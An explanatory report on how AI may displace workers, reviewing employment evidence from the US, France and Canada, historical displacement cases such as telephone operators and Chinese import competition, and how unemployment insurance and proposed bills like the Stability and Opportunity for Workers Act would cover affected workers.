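# Income support and transition policy for workers displaced by AI

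## What problem are these policies meant to solve?

Income support for displaced workers is money that governments pay to people who have lost a job, or part of their earnings, through no fault of their own. Transition policy helps them move into new work through measures such as retraining, job matching or a subsidy for taking a worse-paid job. Rich countries have run programmes of both kinds for decades, mostly with recessions, plant closures and foreign competition in mind. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, economists, legislators and AI companies have argued about whether those programmes would be enough if AI took over a large share of paid work, and what else governments should create if not.

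Displacement means losing a job because the employer no longer needs a person to do the work, as when a translation agency replaces a translator with software. People who quit or are fired for misconduct do not count as displaced.

A displaced worker usually goes some weeks or months without pay. The next job may pay less than the old one, sometimes for good. Many workers displaced by earlier machines and by imports still had lower earnings years later. People who had no job to lose can also be harmed. If a firm that used to hire ten graduates a year now hires six, without dismissing anybody, it has strictly speaking displaced no one, but four people miss the start of a career.

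A programme built for one of these harms can miss the others entirely. Unemployment insurance (UI), the main American programme, makes weekly payments for a limited time to people who lost a job and earned enough beforehand to qualify. It covers the months without pay but generally stops when the worker takes a new full-time job, even a badly paid one. A graduate who has not found a first job gets nothing from it.

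### Evidence on AI and jobs in late 2026

AI can reduce employment by doing some workers' tasks, or increase it by making other workers productive enough that firms want more of them. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concluded that studies could not yet determine the total effect, because too little time had passed and firms' adoption was still modest.

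*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed American figures. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose client firms employ more than 26 million people, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over their tasks, then tracked employment in each group from November 2022. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the three least exposed. Relative to November 2022, employment in the more exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than in the less exposed groups (89 against 110, with the 2022 level set at 100), compared with 15% lower in data to July 2025.

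Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% over the period, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a bad market for them hardly affects the totals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no economy-wide displacement.

The gap opened through hiring. Separations, which include layoffs and resignations, fell for young workers in both exposed and unexposed jobs, and by at least as much in the exposed ones. The harm with the best evidence so far is therefore the loss of entry-level openings, and UI was never designed to reach the people who miss out on them. However, Hyman and colleagues, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed college-educated workers in California. Base pay has not adjusted much, but the base pay of people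 still in work is a poor guide to what displaced workers earn in their next job.

Whether AI caused the gap is harder to settle. According to *Research on AI and the labor market*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, several prominent studies use the same method. They score occupations for exposure to AI, match the scores to employment records, and check whether the two move together. Anything else that affects the same occupations will produce the same pattern. Education is the strongest rival explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the employment growth of young workers differs by about 18 percentage points between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed fifth. The difference halves to about 9 points when they account for the share of college graduates in each occupation. When they also account for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no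 longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may affect employment through graduate jobs, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate. The payroll data alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Some of the divergence also predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

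But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and a similar gap appears in jobs that need no degree. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task outright, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it as an aid. The usage data come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The three economists describe their results as descriptive, not causal, in their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of AI-exposed young workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). That timing fits an AI explanation a little awkwardly, since ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year.

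French data look much the same. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, tracks hires and departures on permanent contracts. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, by March 2026 hiring of people aged 21 to 29 was 28% below its November 2022 level in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% below in the least exposed. Departures also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively. Firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total staff. The headline figure is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the exposed occupations. AI cannot explain all of that drop, since hiring also fell in the least exposed jobs.

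Canada provides the strongest grounds for doubting that AI is displacing workers. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the drop in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure. The Bank of Canada does estimate a higher risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations since 2019. It attributes this to people struggling to get hired, with job losses roughly equal across occupations. Because this trend dates from 2019, it had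 causes that predate generative AI.

Weak hiring, whatever its cause, leads to long spells without pay. *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring, and finds that the longer spells can last almost a year, more than twice as long as in 2023. Some young people stop looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed. Canada's overall unemployment rate fell to 6.5% in June 2026, and young people gained 33,000 jobs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canadian youth found more work in June. Here’s which sectors are hiring* (2026). Trade, interest rates, population and AI all affect the national rate, so no one can determine AI's effect from that rate alone.

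Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees already used generative AI, and firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. The American payroll series ends in June 2026 and the French one in March, so neither reflects the effects of models released after those dates.

### A temporary shock or a lasting shortage of jobs

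Most of the argument over policy depends on whether new jobs will replace the ones AI destroys, and none of this evidence shows whether they will. If they do, displaced workers need income while they search and help moving into the new jobs. If AI leaves the economy permanently short of jobs at decent wages, temporary support will not solve the problem, because there will be too few of those jobs for workers to move into.

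Insurance suits temporary job loss because people in work pay in, and the few who are out of work draw benefits for a while before they go back to paying in. Suppose 100 people earn the same wage, and a levy on those in work gives everyone out of work half of their old pay. (The replacement rate, or the benefit as a share of the previous wage, is then 50%.) The levy is about 2.6% of wages with 5 people out of work, 5.6% with 10, and nearly 17% with 25. Real schemes are messier, since many jobless people never qualify and American states fund unemployment insurance by taxing employers rather than workers, but the same mechanism applies. If the 25 find work again within a couple of years, the government can borrow in the meantime and the levy falls back. If they do not, the levy stays at nearly 17% for the 75 people still working.

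Retraining has a similar limit. A course improves one person's chances of getting a job, but if vacancies are scarce in every field, it lowers someone else's. Benefits based on a former wage also become harder to defend as the years pass, for example when a former lawyer receives three times as much as a former cashier although neither has worked for five years and neither is likely to work again.

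A lasting shortage of jobs calls for redistribution. Governments would have to tax income wherever it had gone and pay people whether or not they were likely to find work. If AI does the work, the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, would fall. A tax system that relies on wages would then collect less just as claims for support grew. Economists have begun to study how such futures would affect public finances. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, for example, set out four budget scenarios.

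People who expect the first kind of future and people who expect the second can agree on all the employment data and still want opposite policies. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) leans towards the first, arguing that effects will be uneven and that policy should therefore be targeted and adaptive, without sweeping intervention. But the two futures would look nearly identical in their first year or two, because unemployment rises in both.

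### Anthropic's three tiers

One way around this is to prepare policies for several levels of damage and apply those that fit what happens. Anthropic (2026) takes this approach in its *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States, published in June. Anthropic develops AI and sells some of the technology whose effects the framework discusses, so it has reason to favour public programmes that make automation easier to accept. The framework sets out three tiers and uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger, meaning the measured condition that switches a policy on.

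At about 5% unemployment, with a lot of movement between jobs underneath, the aim is preparation. Anthropic's lead proposal is an investment account for every American, building on federal accounts that the government now seeds at birth. Holders could draw on the money for retraining or relocation, and the funding could include shares in AI companies. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would do nothing for anyone displaced soon, because they need years to grow. The rest of the list is more conventional:

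- wage insurance, a temporary payment covering part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one
- tax credits for firms that keep workers and move them into substantially different roles
- training grants tied to particular employers
- easier entry to licensed occupations
- better job-matching systems

If unemployment reached about 10%, the level of a severe recession, Anthropic would extend UI automatically and uniformly across states and add help for workers in the hardest-hit industries. It also proposes monthly payments for people whose UI has run out and for new entrants who cannot find work after a documented search. The payments to new entrants are the only cash in the first two tiers for young people who have not been hired, and they start only at twice the first tier's unemployment rate. Anthropic says that at this level it would also support government rules and incentives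 to manage the pace of displacement inside firms, provided they bound every company, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

If unemployment rises above historical peaks, policy would have to replace income for a large part of the workforce. UI would last longer, and payments would shift from a share of the old wage towards a common minimum. Anthropic also lists further options without recommending them: higher capital gains tax, consumption taxes and levies on AI use to raise money, and universal basic income and public wealth funds to distribute it. It does favour much more public spending on work that people do for one another, in fields such as care and teaching.

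Anthropic warns that some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one by "entrenching the link between income and employment" when society needs to loosen it, and it expects to phase out some of its early tools if conditions reach the third tier. A tax credit for keeping workers, for example, keeps a useful team together in a short slump, but in a lasting shortage of jobs it spends public money holding people in jobs that have no future and excludes everyone without a job. Wage insurance seems open to the same objection, since it pays only people who have found work, yet Anthropic would expand it in the third tier.

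The bigger weakness is the trigger. The tiers measure how severe the damage is, not whether it is temporary or lasting. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 and was back below 5% by early 2016. A lasting 10% rate would call for quite different policies, but the rate alone would not show whether it was going to last. The unemployment rate is also slow to reflect a loss of entry-level jobs, particularly once discouraged young people stop looking for work. Anthropic acknowledges part of this and asks governments to watch labour force participation, wages, underemployment and the labour share as well, but it does not say what level of any of them should trigger a response.

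### Which policy addresses which harm

One alternative is to sort the options into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts, as Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) does. The comparison below groups the main types of policy by the harm they address and by whether they still help if the jobs never return.

| Policy | How it works | Main harm it addresses | Still helps if jobs do not return? |
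|---|---|---|---|
| Longer or higher UI | Weekly payments after a job loss, for people with enough past earnings | Months without pay | Only until payments run out |
| Wage insurance | Covers part of the gap between the old wage and a lower new one, for a time | Lasting wage cut, in its early years | Little: the worker must find a job first |
| Retraining and job matching | Prepares people for vacancies and steers them there | Months without pay; lasting wage cut | Little |
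| Guaranteed minimum income | Tops up low incomes to a set floor and shrinks as other income rises | Months without pay, including for people never hired | Yes |
| Universal basic income | Regular cash to everyone, whatever their income or work | All three, but not in proportion to the loss | Yes |
| Higher minimum service level | Guarantees everyone more or better services, such as health care, housing or transport | All three, by lowering household bills | Yes |
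| Job guarantee | A public offer of paid work to anyone who wants it | Missing entry-level jobs; months without pay | Yes |
| Subsidies or rules that slow layoffs | Keep workers with their current employer | Months without pay; can worsen the shortage of entry-level jobs | Delays the loss |

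## What happened to workers displaced by earlier machines and by imports?

Economists have followed several groups of displaced workers for a decade or more. In the best-documented cases, local employment eventually recovered, but younger people and newcomers took most of the new jobs. The displaced workers often ended up in lower-paid jobs or out of work.

### Telephone operators

In 1920 operators connected most American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almost all operators were women, and about 4% of young, white, American-born women in work had the job. (AT&T, which ran most of the network, did not hire Black operators until after 1940.) Between 1920 and 1940 telephone companies installed mechanical switches in more than half of the network, so that callers could dial numbers themselves.

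Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that replaced telephone operators with mechanical switching at different times. They dated the changes from company archives and local newspapers, and concentrated on about 2,850 places with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually switched at once. By 1940, 261 of them had switched. Bigger cities tended to switch earlier, and the comparison adjusts for that. Much of the remaining variation in timing looks close to chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

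Women are hard to follow from one ten-yearly census to the next because most changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators using family trees that genealogists had built online. They compared operators in cities that changed over with operators in cities that did not, and with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood.

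Ten years later, telephone operators whose city had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than they would otherwise have been, a fall of about a third. Few had found other jobs in the telephone industry or on private switchboards. Women who were over 25 at the time of the change were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Among those still working, the change pushed about one in ten into a lower-paying occupation, and the group as a whole was in occupations that paid on average about 5% less than those of operators elsewhere. These pay figures use typical earnings in each occupation, because the census did not ask about individual wages until 1940, so they miss any pay cut within an occupation.

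In a government survey from the time, 51 of 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities had jobs a year later, 18 of them back with the telephone company. Many had spent time unemployed and then earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after telephone exchanges were automated did much better. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately, and because turnover was so high, this may have closed off a first job for 10% to 15% of women in the worst-affected age groups. But Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share of young women in work. Operators' share of young women's jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Women in their early twenties more often took office jobs that paid about as well as operating a switchboard, while teenagers more often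 took restaurant jobs, which paid less.

Most of the growth in typing and secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed such workers before. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore think that employers found new uses for workers who had suddenly become easier to hire. They checked other explanations, such as cheaper telephone service raising business activity, and found little support for them. However, the margin of error on the employment estimate is slightly larger than the number of operator jobs lost, so the data do not firmly exclude a fall in employment of that size. The data also cannot exclude wage changes of up to 10% in either direction.

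### Weavers and shoemakers

Handloom weavers in industrial Britain are the older and more famous case, but the records are much poorer. The cotton trade had about 240,000 of them in the 1820s and only a few tens of thousands by 1850. Their pay had already fallen by more than half since the start of the century, partly because the work was easy to learn and new weavers kept arriving even as the power loom spread. Most worked at home and were paid by the piece. They were seldom laid off, so a benefit triggered by job loss would have done little for them as their earnings fell. Freelance translators and illustrators whose rates fall because of AI are in much the same position.

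According to *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026), American shoemakers whose craft gave way to machine production in the 19th century lost earnings for the rest of their lives.

### Factory workers and Chinese imports

China's exports of manufactured goods grew very quickly in the years around 2001, when it joined the World Trade Organization. American factories that made competing goods closed or cut staff. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) combines payroll records from most American states with census data to follow both local economies and individual workers from 2000 to 2019.

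The study divided the United States into commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents also work. A zone was more exposed if its factories made the kinds of goods in which Chinese imports grew fastest between 2000 and 2007. Because American imports can also rise for domestic reasons, such as a badly run local industry, the study relied on the growth in Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, which American conditions were unlikely to have caused. The estimates compare zones whose exposure differs by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between a fairly exposed zone and an average one.

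By 2010 the more exposed zone had lost factory jobs equal to 0.8% of its original working-age population, and by 2019 the loss had reached 1.4%, or about one factory worker in seven. Growth in other jobs offset only about 60% of the loss in the first decade. Those jobs then grew fast, and by 2019 total employment had grown more than in the less exposed zone, by a margin equal to 2.1% of the original working-age population. Judged only by the number of jobs, the zone appeared to have recovered completely.

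However, the share of working-age residents with a job was still about one percentage point lower than in less exposed zones. Most of the new jobs went to people who had been under 18 in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job. These jobs were largely in health care, schools, shops and hospitality, and more than half of the growth was in jobs that paid in the bottom third of earnings. The number of former factory workers who moved into local service jobs equaled only about a tenth of the growth in those jobs.

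Autor and colleagues also followed people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000. Their employment rate was about one percentage point lower by 2010 and had mostly recovered by 2019, but they were often in worse jobs. Those who had started in the lowest-paid third lost the most employment, and fewer of them moved up. Workers on middling pay became less likely to rise into the top third, even if they stayed in manufacturing in the same area. Autor and colleagues conclude that these workers never fully made up their lost earnings. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the federal programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, was in operation throughout this period.

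These workers became less likely to take a job in another zone, although economists had expected many of them to move away. The reason is unclear. Falling house prices may have made it cheaper to stay. Autor and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, brought money into these zones as former factory workers retired. That money would have paid for many of the new health care jobs. If this is right, public transfers were supporting the local economy as well as the people who received them.

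Most of the long-run decline in factory employment came from young men without degrees who never entered factory work, and layoffs contributed less. The employment gap for young workers in AI-exposed occupations has also opened mainly through reduced hiring.

Germany and Switzerland lost fewer jobs to Chinese imports than the United States did, because their own exports to China grew strongly at the same time.

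### How much a layoff costs

Comparing a worker's pay before and after a layoff is not enough to measure the loss, because pay would have changed anyway, and firms may first lay off their less productive people, who would have earned less in any case. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan set the standard method in 1993. They studied Pennsylvania workers who had spent at least six years with one employer and left when the firm was shedding a large part of its staff, since a mass layoff is weak evidence about any one worker. They measured the loss as the difference, over several years, between these workers' earnings and those of similar long-serving workers who had kept their jobs.

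Displaced workers' earnings began to fall before the layoff, dropped sharply at the layoff, and were still about 25% lower five or six years later. Someone earning $50,000 a year who loses 25% for six years loses $75,000 in total. In most states, unemployment insurance pays at most about half of wages for six months, which would give that worker $12,500.

Pennsylvania was a bad place to lose a job in the early 1980s. Kenneth Couch and Dana Placzek (2010) repeated the Pennsylvania study with later records from Connecticut and found earnings losses of about a third at first and 12% to 15% after six years. Their estimates are probably a better guide to an ordinary labour market. Both studies cover people who had worked for one employer for years and had the most to lose, so neither measures the loss from an average layoff.

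Technological change can deepen the pay cut that follows a layoff, even when it did not cause the layoff. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used the skill requirements in nearly all American online job adverts to measure how fast each occupation was changing. They attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change, which is not an estimate of the share of layoffs it causes. When the new jobs in a worker's old occupation require skills the worker lacks, the worker moves to another occupation where their old skills are still useful but pay less. Braxton and Taska find that workers leaving the occupations most exposed to technological change account for the result.

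Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels produced a newer estimate, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. They used surveys that tracked more than 20,000 Americans, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s, and picked out people who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking. Over the next ten years, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. So about half of the gap comes from losing a job at all and half from losing it in a shrinking occupation. That is close to Braxton and Taska's share, although the two studies measure different things.

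The technology-displaced workers also took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new job. For those displaced in a recession, this gap grew by another three weeks, and the gap in the risk of leaving the labour force grew by five percentage points. Workers who were younger, lived in cities or had degrees lost only about half as much over the decade as the rest.

New technology can hurt experienced workers even where it creates jobs. *Technology and Labor Displacement*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, compared the text of patents with the tasks in each job to separate inventions that replace a worker's tasks from those that help with them. Inventions that replace tasks predicted lower earnings and more job loss for all workers. Inventions that help with tasks were associated with higher employment in the occupation, but older and highly paid workers already in it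 tended to lose earnings. An occupation that is growing because of AI may therefore still contain many workers whom AI has made worse off.

Robots seem to have harmed careers more widely. Petrova and colleagues find that American workers have become much less likely to move into better-paid occupations since 2000, partly because of industrial robots. People who expect lower lifetime earnings also invest less in housing and education.

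### Health

In a 2009 study, Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter matched the Pennsylvania earnings records to death records. Among men with long service, the death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after a layoff and still 10% to 15% higher 20 years later. If the increase lasted for life, a man laid off at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years sooner.

Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie found in 2009 that Swedish men who lost jobs when their workplaces closed had a 44% higher risk of death over the next four years, even though Swedes, unlike many Americans, don't lose their health coverage with their job. Eliason and Storrie found no effect on women and none on men in the longer run. A generous welfare state may therefore limit how long the harm lasts without preventing it.

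Import competition and displacement also harmed people and communities in ways that the unemployment rate does not measure. Some studies that Autor and colleagues review found more deaths linked to risky behaviour in areas exposed to import competition. Others found more crime, more child poverty and lower local tax revenue, which reduced public services when people needed them more. In the Goldman data, people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 bought homes later, built up less wealth and were less likely to be married at any given age.

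### What carries over to AI

Factory jobs were concentrated in particular towns, so when a plant closed, local shops lost customers and the council lost money. The office jobs most exposed to AI exist in almost every city. If AI displaces people a few at a time across the country, fewer local economies should collapse, and telephone operators are a closer parallel than factory workers. Operators' jobs were also spread widely, and the next generation found other work locally fairly easily.

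Many of the women who would have become operators became typists and secretaries instead, and a language model can do much of that work. AI affects many office occupations at once, so the jobs that displaced workers would once have moved into may be shrinking too. When losses are spread across many places, workers also have fewer unaffected areas to move to.

People in AI-exposed jobs tend to have more to fall back on than factory workers had. In a 2026 paper described in a Brookings research review, Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre scored American occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job, based on savings, age, how transferable their skills are, and how many jobs are nearby. Of about 37 million workers in the most exposed quarter, some 26 million are in occupations with above-average scores. About 6 million workers, mostly women and mostly in clerical and administrative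 jobs, are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt.

The score measures what has helped people in the past, when some employers were hiring. Savings help a displaced lawyer get through a long job search, but they do not create job openings. The Goldman study's finding that young workers fared better has a similar weakness. It comes from people who had a job and lost it, so it is weak evidence about graduates whom no firm has hired.

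When demand for a skill falls gradually, the workforce can shrink without many layoffs because some people who have the skill retire and new workers choose other fields. When demand falls sharply, firms lay people off (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*). For telephone operators, the change was abrupt in each city but very slow across the country. The switch in any one city took minutes and eliminated the jobs at once, which Feigenbaum and Gross consider more abrupt than what most at-risk occupations face today. But AT&T took nearly a century to replace its operators with a technology invented in the 1880s (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). Its network was only 32% automatic in 1930, more than a decade after its engineers had begun to recommend the change.

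By contrast, generative AI reached most French firms with 20 or more staff in little more than three years. Firms can use AI without replacing staff, so the comparison probably overstates the difference, but adopting software doesn't require rewiring a city.

Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* estimates that AI will displace 6% to 7% of American workers and raise the unemployment rate by about 0.6 percentage points if this takes ten years. According to *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Goldman's figure doubles to about 1.2 points if firms adopt AI faster or if AI replaces more labour than past technologies did. In the worst combination, it reaches about 2.4 points, or roughly four million people. Even then, Goldman expects displaced workers to find other work in time, based largely on cases like the ones above,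 in which jobs came back.

These cases are weak evidence on whether jobs will come back this time. The operator study and the import study both compare harder-hit places with less affected ones. Effects that were the same everywhere cancel out, so neither study shows how many jobs the country gained or lost overall. If a technology reached every city in the same year, this method would have almost nothing to compare. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, notes that economists still disagree about the effects of industrial robots and the total number of jobs lost to Chinese imports. It also cites a well-known attempt to predict which American jobs would move abroad, which marked about a quarter of them as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those occupations were still growing healthily.

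The Great Depression is the closest case in these studies to a general shortage of jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross found that employment among young women did fall after the switch to dialling in the cities where the initial slump was most severe. The new typing and restaurant jobs had depended on other employers in the city wanting to hire.

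## Can unemployment insurance cover job loss caused by AI?

Many plans for responding to AI job loss start with unemployment insurance because it already pays people within weeks of a layoff. For an office worker who finds another job within six months, it works fairly well in Massachusetts and very badly in Florida.

### How a claim works

Congress created unemployment insurance in 1935, and each state runs its own version within loose federal rules. Employers fund it through a payroll tax, and those that have laid off more people pay a higher rate. States build up reserves from the tax in good years and spend them in bad ones. The Economic Policy Institute points out in *Unemployment Insurance Holding the Line* that benefits also support spending in places where employers are cutting staff.

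A laid-off worker files a claim with the state agency. The agency adds up the worker's earnings over a "base period", usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters, and rejects anyone who earned too little. It also asks the former employer why the job ended. The employer can dispute the claim and has some reason to, because successful claims can raise its tax rate. Once the claim is approved, the worker has to confirm every week or two that they are available for work and looking for it. The Trump administration has proposed a rule that would require more job searches each week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits*.

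The weekly benefit is about half the worker's previous wage, up to a cap that each state sets. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but about a dozen stop sooner.

An office worker who earns $85,000 a year, or $1,635 a week, could lose the job when the employer replaces most of the department with software. The benefit formulas in Massachusetts and Florida would both give this worker about $817 a week, half the old wage, before any cap. The cap in Massachusetts is above $1,000, so the worker would get the full amount for up to 26 weeks, or about $21,200 in all. Florida caps benefits at $275 a week and stops paying after 12 weeks when its unemployment rate is 5% or lower, so the worker would then get $3,300 in all. Six months of the old salary would have been $42,500, so Massachusetts would replace half of it and Florida about 8%.

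A hotel cleaner earning $500 a week would get roughly $250 in either state. Low benefit caps mostly hurt middle and high earners, and many of the occupations most exposed to AI pay well.

### Why the extra weeks arrive late

Extended benefits, a joint federal and state programme that dates from 1970, add 13 weeks (20 in some states) when unemployment is high. The programme's basic trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, the share of workers covered by UI who are drawing benefits. That rate must be at least 5% and at least 20% higher than at the same time in the previous two years.

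If three in ten jobless people draw benefits, a 5% insured unemployment rate implies a total unemployment rate of about 15%. States can choose an additional trigger based on the total unemployment rate, starting at 6.5%, but many have not.

Extra weeks of benefits depend on unemployment being higher than in earlier years, so if unemployment rises and then stays high, they stop after two years. Several states lost extended benefits this way after the Great Recession, when their unemployment was still high. In a lasting shortage of jobs, the same thing would happen everywhere.

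After 2008, Congress passed emergency extensions that raised the maximum duration of unemployment benefits to 99 weeks in the worst-hit states, and it extended benefits again during the pandemic. Both times, unemployed workers depended on Congress to pass a new law quickly and then renew it.

### Who gets nothing

In recent years, fewer than a third of unemployed Americans have received unemployment insurance. Some had quit their jobs and others never applied, but the rules also exclude many people whom AI may affect.

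New graduates cannot claim unemployment insurance because they have no earnings record, and those who find a job may still not qualify after losing it. Suppose someone starts work in July 2026 and loses the job the following March. The standard base period ends in September 2026, so only one quarter of their pay counts, and many states require earnings in at least two.

Unemployment insurance usually doesn't cover gig workers and freelancers, because the companies that hire them as contractors pay no tax into it for their work.

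Some people search for work for longer than their benefits last. Official statistics count someone as long-term unemployed after 27 weeks, a week past the usual maximum for benefits, and Brown's *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (2026) reports that about 2 million Americans were in that position in September 2026. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* traces the programme's limits to a design in which contributions on wages pay for benefits tied to wages, so people without a wage record cannot claim. It also argues that, unless Congress acts, the system is unprepared for a sudden wave of unemployed people.

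### Denmark, and the case for union-run benefits

Denmark's system is more generous mainly because it pays benefits for longer. It replaces 90% of the old wage up to a cap, which was about 21,000 kroner a month in 2025, or roughly $3,000. The $85,000 worker would hit the cap and receive somewhat less per week than in Massachusetts, but the payments can last up to two years, so the total could exceed $70,000. Graduates who join the scheme soon after finishing a course of at least 18 months can draw a reduced benefit for up to a year without having had a job.

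Danish workers have unemployment insurance only if they join an unemployment fund, usually one linked to a trade union, and pay a monthly contribution. The state covers much of the cost of benefits. Members must look for work and attend meetings and training to keep their payments. Anyone who never joined a fund has to rely on means-tested social assistance.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, wants American unions to have a larger role in UI. In a 2020 brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, he and Alix Gould-Werth argued that unions could tell workers about the benefits and help them claim, and that this would give workers a reason to join. In a fuller version, closer to the Danish system, unions would run the benefits themselves with public money. The United States has had something similar on a small scale since the 1950s, when the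 car workers' union negotiated employer-funded payments on top of UI.

Some evidence suggests that unions help people get the benefits they are owed. John Budd and Brian McCall found in 1997 that laid-off blue-collar workers from union jobs were about 23% more likely to receive UI than similar non-union workers. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and only about 6% do in the private sector, where most of the exposed office jobs are. Unions would have to organise those workplaces before they could run anything, so the plan looks more like a way to rebuild unions over decades than a response to layoffs in the next few years.

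### The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a draft bill on 23 October 2026 that would raise benefits nationally. Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren are co-sponsors, and no Republican has joined them.

The federal government cannot simply order states to pay more. The bill instead adds conditions to the part of the tax code under which employers get a credit against federal unemployment tax. With the credit, an employer normally pays $42 a year per worker, and without it $420. A state that ignored the new conditions would make all of its employers pay ten times as much. According to the bill's text, the Senate Finance Committee's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), states would have until January 2028 to:

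- pay benefits for at least 26 weeks
- replace at least 75% of earnings in the worker's best-paid quarter, up to the state's cap
- set that cap at no less than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage
- count the most recently completed quarter when deciding whether someone earned enough
- stop turning people away just because they want part-time work, if they are looking for 20 hours a week or half their usual hours

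The worker in the March example would gain from the fourth rule because two quarters of pay would count, which many states already allow. The effect on the $85,000 worker depends on local wages. The table assumes that the average weekly wage is about $1,350 in Florida and $1,900 in Massachusetts, and that the states do only what the bill requires.

| | Weekly benefit | Weeks | Total | Share of six months' pay |
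|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida now | $275 | 12 | $3,300 | 8% |
| Florida under the bill | about $900 | 26 | about $23,400 | 55% |
| Massachusetts now | $817 | 26 | about $21,200 | 50% |
| Massachusetts under the bill | about $1,226 | 26 | about $31,900 | 75% |

The bill would also give people more weeks of benefits when unemployment is high. It builds on an earlier bill from 2025, and Senator Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) lists the extra weeks in that version. Under the 2025 bill, claimants would get 13 more weeks when state or national unemployment reaches 5.5%, 26 at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%. The first 13 weeks would also start if the national rate rose half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. The federal government would pay the whole cost instead of half, as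 it does now, and the 20% comparison with earlier years would end.

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* and Blake's (2026) *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* both describe the 2026 bill's maximum at 8.5% as 52 weeks, double today's usual 26. In the 2025 bill, the 52 weeks came on top of the regular 26, for a total of 78. The 2026 bill has matching sections on extended benefits, so the reports may have left out the regular weeks.

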